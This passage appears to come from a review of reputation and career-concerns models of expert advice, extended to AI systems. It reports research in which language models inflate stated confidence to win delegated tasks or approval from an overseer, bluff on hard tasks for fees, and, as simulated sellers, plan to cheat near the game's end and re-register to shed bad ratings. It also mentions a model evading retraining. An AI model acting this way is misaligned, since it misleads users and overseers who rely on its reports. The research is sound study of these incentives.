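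The mechanic is worried about seeming dishonest, not incompetent, so this isn't a career-concerns model in quite the same sense as the others. Hidden outcomes also harm the good mechanic, who would be much better off if customers could find out that a car had really needed a new engine. Advisers in Camara and Dupuis's model, by contrast, benefit when nobody can check them. In the MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes cases like the mechanic's as ones where reputation gives people incentives for the wrong kind of effort.

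The result depends on each customer coming only once. A new customer has no reason to accept a bad deal today so that others can learn whether the mechanic is good. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided if everyone involved has long-run objectives, as a company with a large fleet of cars might.

### Whether a high reputation makes agents cautious

The guru effect is one reason why respected experts might avoid risky advice. Another is that they may have more to lose. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, consider an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about her, or a risky one, whose result everyone sees if her client tries it. Let G be what she gains in reputation if the risk succeeds, L what she loses if it fails, and b any bonus for success. She recommends the risky option if she thinks its chance of success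 is at least

c = L / (G + b + L).

A higher reputation makes her more cautious if it increases the loss from failure (L) at least as much as the gain from success (G), when each increase is weighted by the probability of that outcome (1 − c for failure and c for success).

Suppose evaluators believe that risky recommendations succeed 80% of the time for able experts and 60% for ordinary ones. There is no bonus, and the expert values every point of reputation equally. An expert with a reputation of 20% would rise to 25% after a success and fall to 11% after a failure, so she needs a 64% chance of success to make a risky recommendation. An expert with a reputation of 80% would rise only to 84% and fall to 67%, so she needs a 76% chance. Evaluators already expect her to succeed, so they learn less from a success and more from a failure.

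Lukyanov and Vlasova also suggest that senior experts are more cautious because clients are more likely to follow their advice, which makes failures more visible. But that can't explain the higher cutoff in their model. If a client is twice as likely to try the risky option, he is twice as likely to see a failure but also twice as likely to see a success, so the cutoff doesn't change.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats G and L as fixed, but both depend on which risks evaluators expect her to recommend. If she received no bonus and her pay were proportional to her reputation, she would end up recommending nothing, for the same reason that Holmstrom's manager never invested.

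A bonus for success can prevent this, but it also changes how caution varies with reputation. If the success rates stay at 80% and 60% and the bonus is worth a tenth as much as a perfect reputation, the cutoff is 37% for an expert with a reputation of 20% and 48% for one at 80%. For an expert at 95%, it falls to 29%, because neither result would change her reputation much and the bonus therefore matters more to her.

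A high reputation can also make experts bolder if success is especially valuable near the top, for example because only people who are already highly regarded can win a major promotion. Suppose there is no bonus and an expert always loses 0.1 from a failure. If a success is worth 0.05 to a junior expert and 0.15 to a senior one, the junior needs a 67% chance of success to take the risk and the senior needs only 40%.

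Lukyanov and Vlasova predict that, where their condition holds, senior advisers will propose fewer risky options but succeed more often with those they do propose. They don't test this. The studies of forecasters suggest the opposite, since older forecasters tended to stray further from the consensus. But a forecaster's prediction is compared with the outcome however cautious she is, so those studies are weak evidence about advisers who can avoid being tested.

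In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), the result of a recommendation also depends on how hard the client works. An expert who finds a project promising can certify it or stay silent, and the client can't proceed without her certificate. She doesn't know her own ability. Suppose that able experts' assessments are right 80% of the time and ordinary experts' 60%, and that half of all experts are able. If the project succeeds, her reputation (the probability that she is able) rises from 50% to 57%, however hard the client worked. If it fails, her reputation falls further the harder he worked. It falls to 46% if his effort gave a sound project a 50% chance of success, because poor execution may explain the failure, and to 38% if his effort gave it a 90% chance.

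Making effort easier for the client can therefore lead the expert to withhold her certificate. He would work harder, which would make the project more valuable but also make a failure more revealing. She may prefer not to certify if she dislikes uncertainty about her future income, for much the same reason that Davies's experts give simple advice. If she valued every point of reputation equally, she would certify any promising project that the client was willing to carry out. Reducing the fixed cost of starting a project never has this effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works.

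Lukyanov and Vlasova show that making effort easier can lead an expert to advise less, but not that it usually does. They also find that even a risk-averse expert may not become steadily more or less cautious as her reputation rises. She may advise at some levels of reputation but not at others in between, so a success can raise her reputation to a level where she stops advising. Once people are almost certain of her ability, she will advise again, because one more result can hardly change their opinion.

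## How training and selection can reward overclaiming in AI systems

In the economic models, advisers and managers choose what to say with future work in mind. An AI system may not want future work, but it can still end up overclaiming if its developers reward or keep systems that overclaim. Overclaiming means reporting more ability, confidence or success than the system's own information supports.

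AI systems could come to overclaim in three ways. A model might reason about its own prospects, as a human adviser does. Training might reinforce confident answers until they become a habit. Or developers and users might compare several models and keep the one that looks best. Only the first requires the model to care what happens to it later.

### A model that thinks about its next job

In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) apply the career model to AI almost unchanged. They expect AI agents to compete for work, choosing which jobs to accept and how much computing power to spend on each to maximise expected future profit. Clients judge an agent by its past work, reviews and scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and they pay more for a better reputation. The agent can also test its own ability privately, so it usually knows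 more about it than its clients do. It would then have the same reason to exaggerate as Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisers who know how good they are.

Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns future markets and assumes that agents maximise profit, so it isn't evidence that existing models do. For an existing model to overclaim in this way, it would have to recognise that its answer could affect later assignments, prefer one outcome to another, and change its answer because of that preference. Researchers can look for this by telling a model which decisions will depend on its stated confidence.

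A model might also pursue its developer's profit instead of its own. Many companies charge by the amount of text a model produces, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this would give a profit-seeking agent a reason to write too much. The model would then be serving its developer's career concerns and would not need any of its own.

### Keeping the model that looks best

Suppose a company tests two language models (systems that generate text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) on 100 questions, and each has learned the answers to 60. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If the company counts only right answers, the second model scores 70 to the first's 60, so the company keeps it. Its users then get 30 false answers for every 100 questions, whereas the first model would have given them none.

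This doesn't require either model to detect that anyone is choosing between them. The guessing model could even outscore a model that can reliably answer more questions. If it could reliably answer only 54 of the 100 questions and guessed right on a quarter of the rest, it would average 65.5, more than a cautious model that could reliably answer 65.

The company could correct for this, much as Holmstrom's market subtracts the effort it expects. If it knew that the guessing model never abstains and guesses right a quarter of the time, it could infer from the score of 70 that the model knows 60 answers. But a ranking by accuracy doesn't include this correction, so a company that relies on it can keep misjudging the models.

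OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly ahead on accuracy. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

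The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. It also suggests a limit to the selection argument, because OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy. Developers consider other measures too, and how strongly selection favors guessing depends partly on how many of those measures also reward it.

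### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most mainstream evaluations of language models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so its expected score is higher if it guesses than if it abstains. Abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

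They call the proof trivial, so the argument depends on how common this kind of grading is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and under the marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Language models also mark some answers in three of the other nine, and they sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

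A penalty for wrong answers can change the best response. Suppose the developer wants a model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer now loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. With t at 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and the guessing model in the earlier example would score 40 against the cautious model's 60. Unlike the Brier score, this rule doesn't ask the model to state a probability. It asks only whether the model is sure enough to answer, and Kalai and colleagues want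 the instructions to state t so that the model can tell what "sure enough" means.

A developer can change how a test is scored, but users who choose a model after trying it for an afternoon are more like Backus and Little's regulator, who had no scoring system to change.

OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause" false answers, but that they matter because they motivate developers to build models that guess. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text, also leads to false answers, for reasons unrelated to looking competent. Kalai and colleagues show that the resulting model should make some mistakes even if the text contained none, because arbitrary facts like birthdays can't be inferred from patterns in the text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model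 to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

So a false answer alone isn't evidence that anyone rewarded the model for seeming able. Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why false answers survive the later stages of training, which are supposed to remove them. Their argument about incentives establishes what the best test-taker would do, but not how close real models come to doing it.

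### Training that reinforces confident answers

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers that earn high rewards more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a common version in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, as in most benchmarks.

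Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question that it can't answer. It says "I don't know" four times and guesses four times, and one guess happens to be right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average reward is 0.125. Many training methods make responses that score above the average more likely and responses that score below it less likely. The lucky guess scored 0.875 above the average, and the other seven attempts each scored 0.125 below. In total, the four guesses scored 0.5 above the average and the four "I don't know" answers scored 0.5 below, so the model will guess more often next time, even if it neither foresees the reward nor wants it.

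Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's calibration worse, and they add a Brier score to counteract this. But a right-or-wrong reward mainly explains why a model would answer when it should abstain. It doesn't explain why the model would sound sure of itself, since a correct answer earns 1 point however confidently the model states it. A model would be rewarded for sounding sure only if the reward also depended on how the answer sounds.

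Training may encourage overclaiming when people supply the reward. Many developers ask human raters to choose the better of two answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as rewards. If the raters prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher. *The Polite Liar* (2025) asserts that this happens and that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate. The essay bases this on a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, which was about summarising text and is at best indirect evidence of how raters treat an admission of ignorance.

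Other evidence points the same way but isn't conclusive. OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That model dates from 2023, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the reward made calibration worse. A larger study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), with 3,075 participants, found that most users came to prefer an AI system that flattered them because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. But a preference for affirmation may not reward overclaiming, since a system can affirm someone while expressing plenty of doubt.

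Raters probably have some preference for confident answers, given how clients treat human experts. A good test would show raters pairs of answers that differ only in stated confidence, with some of the answers wrong, but none of these studies did this.

### When a confident report earns permission to act

Rewarding calibration may not be enough if confidence also brings other benefits. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider a system that states its chance of success before it acts, such as a programming agent that says it is 92% confident in a change to some code. An overseer uses the report to decide whether to let it go ahead alone. If the system's true chance of success is p and it reports r, its expected payoff, apart from a constant, is

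−wC × (r − p)² + wA × q(r) × R.

Here wC is the weight on calibration, which the Brier score measures, and wA is the weight on autonomy, meaning permission to act without asking. The function q(r) is the probability that the overseer approves a report of r, and R is the reward for doing the task.

Suppose the probability of approval simply equals the report, and R is 1. Raising the report slightly then always gains wA, while the cost in calibration grows as the report moves away from the truth. The two balance when the report exceeds the truth by

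wA/(2wC).

If wC is 1 and wA is 0.2, the system adds ten percentage points to every report. When the true chance is 60%, it reports 70%, which loses 0.01 in calibration and gains 0.02 in approval. Reporting 80% would lose 0.04 and gain 0.04, so the system would do no better than if it honestly reported 60%. If R were 0.5, or if approval rose half as quickly with the report, the system would add five points.

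Unlike in cheap talk, the system incurs a larger penalty for a bigger lie, so its exaggeration settles at a fixed amount. An overseer who knows the weights can then subtract the ten points. This correction fails only near the top of the scale, where the system reports everything above 90% as 100%.

Most overseers would set a threshold instead. Suppose the overseer approves any report of at least 80%. In general, a system whose true chance p is below the threshold will exaggerate if

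wA × R > wC × (threshold − p)².

If wC is 1 and approval is worth 0.04 to the system (wA × R), it will claim 80% whenever its true chance is between 60% and 80%. If its true chance is 59%, it will report 59%, because the penalty for claiming 80% would be larger than the value of approval.

An overseer who expects this can raise the threshold. If he wants to approve only tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, he can ask for 90%. Systems with a true chance between 70% and 90% will all claim 90%, but for those below 70%, approval isn't worth exaggerating that much. He approves exactly the tasks he wanted to, although many of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that no other approval rule could do better in this case. But if approval is worth 0.16, even a threshold of 100% won't work, because every system with a true chance of at least 60% will claim 100%.

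The trilemma is that a system can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and get approval. Suppose the best way to do a task succeeds 60% of the time and approval requires 80% confidence. The system can report 60% and wait for a human, report 80% and go ahead, or switch to an easier version of the task that it can complete 80% of the time. The trilemma follows almost directly from the definitions, and an overseer who sets an 80% threshold presumably wants to stop tasks with a 60% chance of success. The incentive to exaggerate is the more useful result, and Lovén and colleagues propose ways to remove it, such as having a separate system report the confidence.

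The result also depends on a strict definition of calibration. Suppose that half of a system's tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 70% chance. If it reports 82.5% for every task, it will succeed about 82.5% of the time and will always pass the threshold. It is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but its reports don't show which tasks are riskier. Lovén and colleagues rule this out by requiring each report to match the chance of success on that task.

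The formulas describe a system that knows p and decides what to report, but this isn't a claim about how language models think. The payoff represents what training rewards, and the formulas show that some common forms of training would push an honest model's reports upward. With a strict threshold for approval, though, a small exaggeration isn't rewarded. A model that moves from an honest 60% to 65% becomes less calibrated and still gets no approval, so training pushes it back toward 60%. It will learn to say 80% only if its reports already vary enough to reach 80% now and then.

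### An experiment with 540 settings

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect of selection on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model that Alibaba released in 2024. They gave it 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and collected 32 answers to each task in each of five runs. A program then scored up to 32 answers per task and chose the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N selection. It scored each answer by its calibration, plus a bonus if the model's confidence reached a threshold. In each run, the researchers tested every combination of six answer-set sizes, six bonus sizes and three thresholds, for a total of 540 configurations.

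They measured confidence by the average probability that the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. An earlier version had asked the model to state its confidence, but it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, so there was almost no variation to analyse.

Suppose two wrong answers have confidence of 65% and 72%, and only the second meets the 70% threshold for the bonus. Their Brier penalties are 0.42 and 0.52, so a program that selects only for calibration picks the less confident one. A bonus of 0.25 cuts the net penalty of the more confident answer to 0.27, so a program that includes the bonus picks that one instead.

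On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 70%, 66% of the answers chosen with a bonus had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% both without selection and with random selection. With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average Brier score from about 0.27 to about 0.39, where lower is better. All five predictions the researchers tested held for Qwen and for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. The researchers disclose that they changed the tests for two of the predictions after fixing their original plan.

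The program had access to the right answers and received the bonus directly, and the model never changed. A program that prefers confident answers will tend to choose them, so much of this result was close to guaranteed. The experiment does show that a model's ordinary answers vary enough in confidence for selection to have a large effect. It can't show whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to inflate its confidence, or whether the model would then do so on new tasks, and Lovén and colleagues leave those questions open.

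Choosing answers partly for calibration and partly for confidence still gave much better results than taking the model's first answer, which gave a Brier score of about 0.55. This also supports rewarding calibration, though the average score does not show it.

### Where the career analogy breaks down

Promoting a manager raises his pay without changing his ability, whereas retraining changes the model itself and may not give it anything comparable to pay. Training can still reinforce guesses, as the example with eight attempts shows, but this difference affects how quickly behaviour responds to new incentives. A strategic forecaster can return to her best estimate as soon as her prize disappears, but a model with a habit of guessing will keep guessing after its developer changes the scoring, until more training removes the habit.

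A model that reasons about its prospects might try to avoid retraining by looking good enough that its developer leaves it alone. Holmstrom's manager never has this motive.

Developers can also test a model far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. The formula in Lovén and colleagues' paper implies that 600 results are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten points with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction, and that five points requires about 2,400. A forecaster surveyed twice a year would need three centuries to produce 600 results, but a developer can run that many copies of a model in an afternoon. A long record should also weaken the incentive, as it does for Holmstrom's manager, because one more result would hardly change anyone's estimate.

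But more testing helps only if the test measures the right thing. If the company in the earlier example asked 10,000 questions instead of 100, it would find that the guessing model scores 70%, within about a point, and would choose it with even more confidence. Zhang and colleagues note that benchmarks may also be a poor guide to performance at work. And because copies of one model can do many jobs at once, a good result on a single test can lead companies to give a model far more work than one person could do.

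The last difference is that a career requires an agent who persists over time. A model may always be close to the position of Holmstrom's manager in his final year, since it often keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, and its developer may replace it within months. If it saw its successor as a different agent, it would have little reason to build a reputation that would benefit only the successor. It is unclear what, if anything, a model would count as itself. Candidates include a single conversation, one trained model, and the whole series of models sold under one name.

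This is a serious objection to the idea that models overclaim to protect their prospects, but it barely weakens the argument that selection can reward overclaiming. A company that keeps the guessing model and builds the next version from it will pass on the habit of guessing, even if neither model cares about the other.

### What happens when the stakes or the audience change

The three routes can produce the same false claim, but how a model reacts when it learns that the stakes are higher, or that someone will check its answer, should depend on the route.

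| Route | More depends on the answer | Someone will check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons about its prospects | It overclaims more as soon as it learns this | It overclaims less if the check is likely to expose it |
| Training reinforces confident answers | Little change, unless training rewarded different answers when stakes were high | Little change, unless training rewarded different answers when someone was checking |
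| People keep the model that looks best | No change in any one model, but developers may try more candidates | No change in any one model, but a different one may win |

As in Backus and Little's model, an AI system that reasons about its prospects won't necessarily admit ignorance if the evaluator checks only whether its answer was right. It should become more candid if it learns that the evaluator can tell which questions were unanswerable, and it should lose its reason to overclaim if it believes nobody will use the answer to judge it.

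Higher stakes can strengthen selection without changing any model's behaviour, by leading companies to try more candidates. Suppose that one in ten candidate models is a habitual guesser and that all the candidates know the same amount. A company that tries five has a 41% chance of including at least one guesser, and one that tries twenty has an 88% chance. If the company ranks candidates by accuracy and at least one is a guesser, a guesser will usually win.

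If training rewarded bold answers on tests that looked important and cautious answers elsewhere, a model may overclaim more when the stakes rise because it is responding to the word "important", rather than reasoning about its future. Researchers can make that explanation less plausible by describing the stakes in a way that training is unlikely to have covered. A model that doesn't react at all is also hard to interpret, because it may not treat the researcher's description of the stakes as true. The other two routes are easier to test, since a developer can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the candidates it rejected with the one it kept.

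## What a language model reports when its confidence decides who does the task

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell a language model its true chance of success at a task and see what it reports when it has a reason to claim more. The model plays the role of an AI agent in a game where it earns a fee only if a user gives it the task.

Suppose the user is a programmer with several features to build. For each one, the agent reports its confidence, and she decides whether to delegate it or build it herself. A finished feature is worth 1 to her. Building it herself always works but takes effort she values at 0.50. If she delegates, she pays 0.10 whether or not the agent succeeds. She therefore does best to delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

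Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which, and it can report high or low confidence. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one 20%. Some agents are honest and always report the truth, while others are strategic and report whatever they expect will earn them the most in fees. The user has to infer both ability and honesty from reports and results. Like the investors who turn down a start-up, a user who doesn't delegate a task never learns how the agent would have done.

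The theory covers two rounds. A strategic agent's first report affects both the fee it can earn immediately and whether the user trusts it in the second round.

### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user thinks half of all agents are honest and half are able, and expects even the strategic ones to tell the truth. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. Able agents have more easy tasks, so the report raises her belief that the agent is able from 50% to 80%. If the agent fails, her belief stays at 80%, because every agent fails on 15% of its easy tasks.

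If the user expects honest reports, a strategic agent with a hard task can claim high confidence and collect the fee, and she will attribute its failure to bad luck. If it truthfully reported low confidence, it would earn nothing and her belief in its ability would fall to 20%. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium.

In the last round, strategic agents have no reputation left to protect, so they always report high confidence. The user may still delegate. With the same beliefs as before, 50 of every 100 tasks are easy and another 25 are hard tasks on which strategic agents bluff. An agent that reports high confidence then has a 62% chance of success, just enough for the user to delegate. If only 40% of agents were honest, the chance would be 59%, and she would do every task herself.

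### How much a failure costs the agent

In the first round, the agent may lose the second fee if it bluffs and fails. Arghal and colleagues divide the user's beliefs into three regions by how her trust would change if strategic agents bluffed on every hard task.

Her trust is fragile if she keeps it after a success but loses it after a failure. This happens when she starts out thinking that half of all agents are honest and half are able. After a success, she expects a high report in the next round to be right 68% of the time, but after a failure only 45%. Her trust is robust if she keeps it even after a failure. If she starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest, she still expects a high report to be right 62% of the time after the agent fails. Her trust is exposed if she loses it whenever she delegates after a high report, even if the agent succeeds. This can happen because strategic agents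 make more high reports than honest ones, so a high report makes her more suspicious. With these payoffs, it happens only in a narrow range of beliefs, for example when she is 85% sure that the agent is honest and almost certain that it isn't able.

When trust is robust, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. When trust is fragile, its choice depends on δ, the weight it gives to the first fee, with the remaining 1 − δ on the second. A bluff gains it the first fee but has an 85% chance of costing it the second. It therefore bluffs on every hard task if

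δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means a δ above about 0.46. When trust is exposed, a bluff is certain to cost it the second fee, so the threshold rises to 0.5.

Below the threshold, strategic agents bluff on some hard tasks and tell the truth about others. In the example where half of all agents are honest and half are able, the equations imply that strategic agents bluff on 65% of hard tasks. If they bluffed less often, a low report would mainly suggest low ability. The user wouldn't delegate in the next round either, so telling the truth wouldn't protect the agent's chance of future work. If they bluffed more often, a low report would be such strong evidence of honesty that agents would gain more from telling the truth than from bluffing. The rate depends only on the user's beliefs, so below the threshold a more patient agent doesn't bluff any less.

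An agent might also report low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. In the equilibria where the meaning is reversed, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones. In some of these equilibria, the user delegates only after a low report, so an agent with a hard task can report high confidence to avoid being given the task and seen to fail.

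These results also assume that able and less able strategic agents report the same way, and that in the last round the user and the agent never settle on an outcome when another would be better for both.

### What the model claimed

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model that it was an able, strategic agent and should maximise its fees. They also gave it its true chance of success, the user's beliefs about it and the value of δ. Before choosing a report, the model had to state its expected earnings in each round from each possible report. The prompt described the user as perfectly rational, and the researchers calculated what she would do.

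The experiment combined 25 sets of beliefs about honesty and ability with four values of δ, giving 100 states. In each state, the model gave 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. It claimed high confidence in 98% of its reports on easy tasks and 56% of those on hard ones. On hard tasks, it did so at least half the time in 75 of the 100 states. Poor self-knowledge can't explain the high-confidence reports on hard tasks, because the prompt had just stated that the model would probably fail.

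In nine of the 25 combinations of beliefs, no report would affect the agent's pay in equilibrium, but the model still claimed high confidence on about 47% of hard tasks. In the other 16 combinations, it did so on about 61%. The table compares the model's bluffing in those 16 with the theory.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trust: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
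| Robust trust: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, as the theory predicts for fragile trust. But it did the same when trust was robust and a failure would have had no consequences for it. The close match for fragile trust at low values of δ is also partly a coincidence of averaging, because the theory's rates for individual combinations of beliefs range from 14% to 93%, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%.

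The earnings the model said it expected suggest that it bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how far the user trusted it. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When the second fee was guaranteed, it expected to earn only 44% of that fee. It seems to have pursued the fee fairly consistently, since it chose the report its own figures favoured 95% of the time when they favoured one. This explanation is only statistical, because the model gave its figures and its report in the same response.

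The results also changed with the wording of the prompt, and four other versions produced bluffing rates between 62% and 86%. In one of them, the researchers asked the model to predict the user's decisions, and most of the pay it missed came from not acting on its own predictions. The tendency to bluff is therefore much better established than the 56% figure or the explanation for it. The experiment can't test the theory of under-reporting, because the model hardly ever reported low confidence on an easy task.

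The most important limitation is that the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to maximise its fees. The experiment shows that the model can change its report to protect later fees under that instruction, but not that it would seek the work without it.

### Real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. The researchers gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. They asked each question once on its own and once as the first round of the game, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

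| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. They tried a shorter prompt, one that allowed longer answers and one without the instruction to reason, and accuracy fell by about six points each time. Part of the change may therefore not be strategic.

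The reports were less informative in the game, which is more worrying for a user. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time if asked plainly and 74% of the time in the game. It also reported exactly 100% confidence for 56% of its answers in the game.

The researchers then looked at questions where the model's plain confidence had been below 60%, the level at which the user would delegate. In the game, it reported at least 60% on about 65% of them. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since a model's confidence can vary between attempts and the researchers chose these questions for their low first figure. But a similar prompt in the first experiment gave a bluffing rate of 62%, so the model seems to overclaim about as often when it has to estimate its own chances.

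### What the false reports cost the user

Compared with doing the work herself, the user gains 0.25 on average from each easy task she delegates and loses 0.45 from each hard one. Suppose again that half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are honest, and strategic agents bluff on 56% of hard tasks. Of every 100 tasks, she then gains 12.5 from the 50 easy ones and loses 6.3, about half of that gain, from the 14 hard ones on which agents bluff.

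Knowing about the bluffs would not help her. A high report still means a 70% chance of success, so she should still delegate, and she can't tell which of the 64 high reports are false. Arghal and colleagues call this kind of loss information destruction.

Now suppose that only 10% of agents are honest and the others bluff on every hard task. The 45 bluffs lose her 20.25, which is more than the 12.5 she would have gained from an honest agent, so she has a net loss of 7.75. If she knew how the agent reported, she would stop delegating and avoid this net loss, which the researchers call exploitation. She would still miss the gain of 12.5.

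Calculations based on the model's reports from the 100 states show that a user who takes every report at face value loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. Information destruction accounts for 71% of this loss and exploitation for the other 29%. She could recover the loss from exploitation if she knew how the agent reported and how common honest and able agents were.

The model reported only in the first round. For the second, the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff, and about two thirds of the loss falls there. The user loses roughly 46% of the possible gain in the first round, where the calculation uses the model's actual reports, and 90% in the second. The percentages also depend on the payoffs that the researchers chose. A user who could easily fix a failed task would lose much less.

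More capable agents would do less damage, but they would still do some. If every agent is strategic and able, the trusting user still loses 36% of the possible gain. If none is able, she loses 562% of it, because she hands over so many tasks that fail. She breaks even when about 64% are able. Above about 73%, she does better than a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates how many agents are able, because that user gives up on them too easily.

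### Agents that compete for jobs

The user in the Confidence Game always draws the right conclusion from a report and a failure. Other simulations show the effects of reputation when a platform follows a simpler rule or when the clients are also language models.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market called AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, the platform listed 16 jobs, and agents could either bid for work or train to improve a skill. An agent could do up to three jobs at once. The platform scored each bid by price and by the agent's public reputation, which depended on the measured quality of its recent work. Reputation counted somewhat more than price, but cutting a bid by a quarter helped an agent as much as a 21% better reputation.

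Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies. The best reputation among the models did not win the most work.

| | Share of the market | Reputation, out of 5 | Average winning bid, as a share of the client's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 86% |

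Clients normally paid a fixed fee, so better work raised an agent's later earnings only through its reputation. When clients paid according to quality, agents trained more and clients benefited more. How much more the agents trained varied with how the platform calculated reputation. Reputation gave agents some reason to improve, as it gave Holmstrom's manager a reason to work, but direct pay for quality gave them a stronger one.

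Reputation can also concentrate work among a few AI agents, because a successful agent can take on many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues simulated agents that acted at random and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills, each with its own reputation.

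The agents in AI-Work never describe their own ability, so the simulation can't show whether they would exaggerate it. It does suggest that agents benefit from privately knowing their ability. When the prompt told agents to compare their reputation with their actual competitiveness, their average market share rose from 10.2% to 14.8%.

### Sellers who can lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which sellers could lie about the quality of their goods. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both sellers and buyers. A seller made a profit of 4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly and 6 on a poor one advertised as high-quality. Buyers discovered the quality after paying and could rate the seller, but the ratings appeared only after a delay.

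On average, sellers misrepresented about 46 of 357 sales, or 13%, when only ratings restrained them. The average fell to 14 sales when sellers could also stake money on their claims. The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter, much as Holmstrom's manager stops working in his last year. In about 63% of the answers to another question, sellers indicated that they intended to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity.

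Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market only five times, and the amount of cheating varied widely between runs. Unexpectedly, sellers made only 7 to 10 dishonest sales on average under the same rating system when they could talk to each other and received messages about financial pressure. The level of cheating in one such market is therefore a poor guide to the level in another.

### Experts whose clients don't punish them

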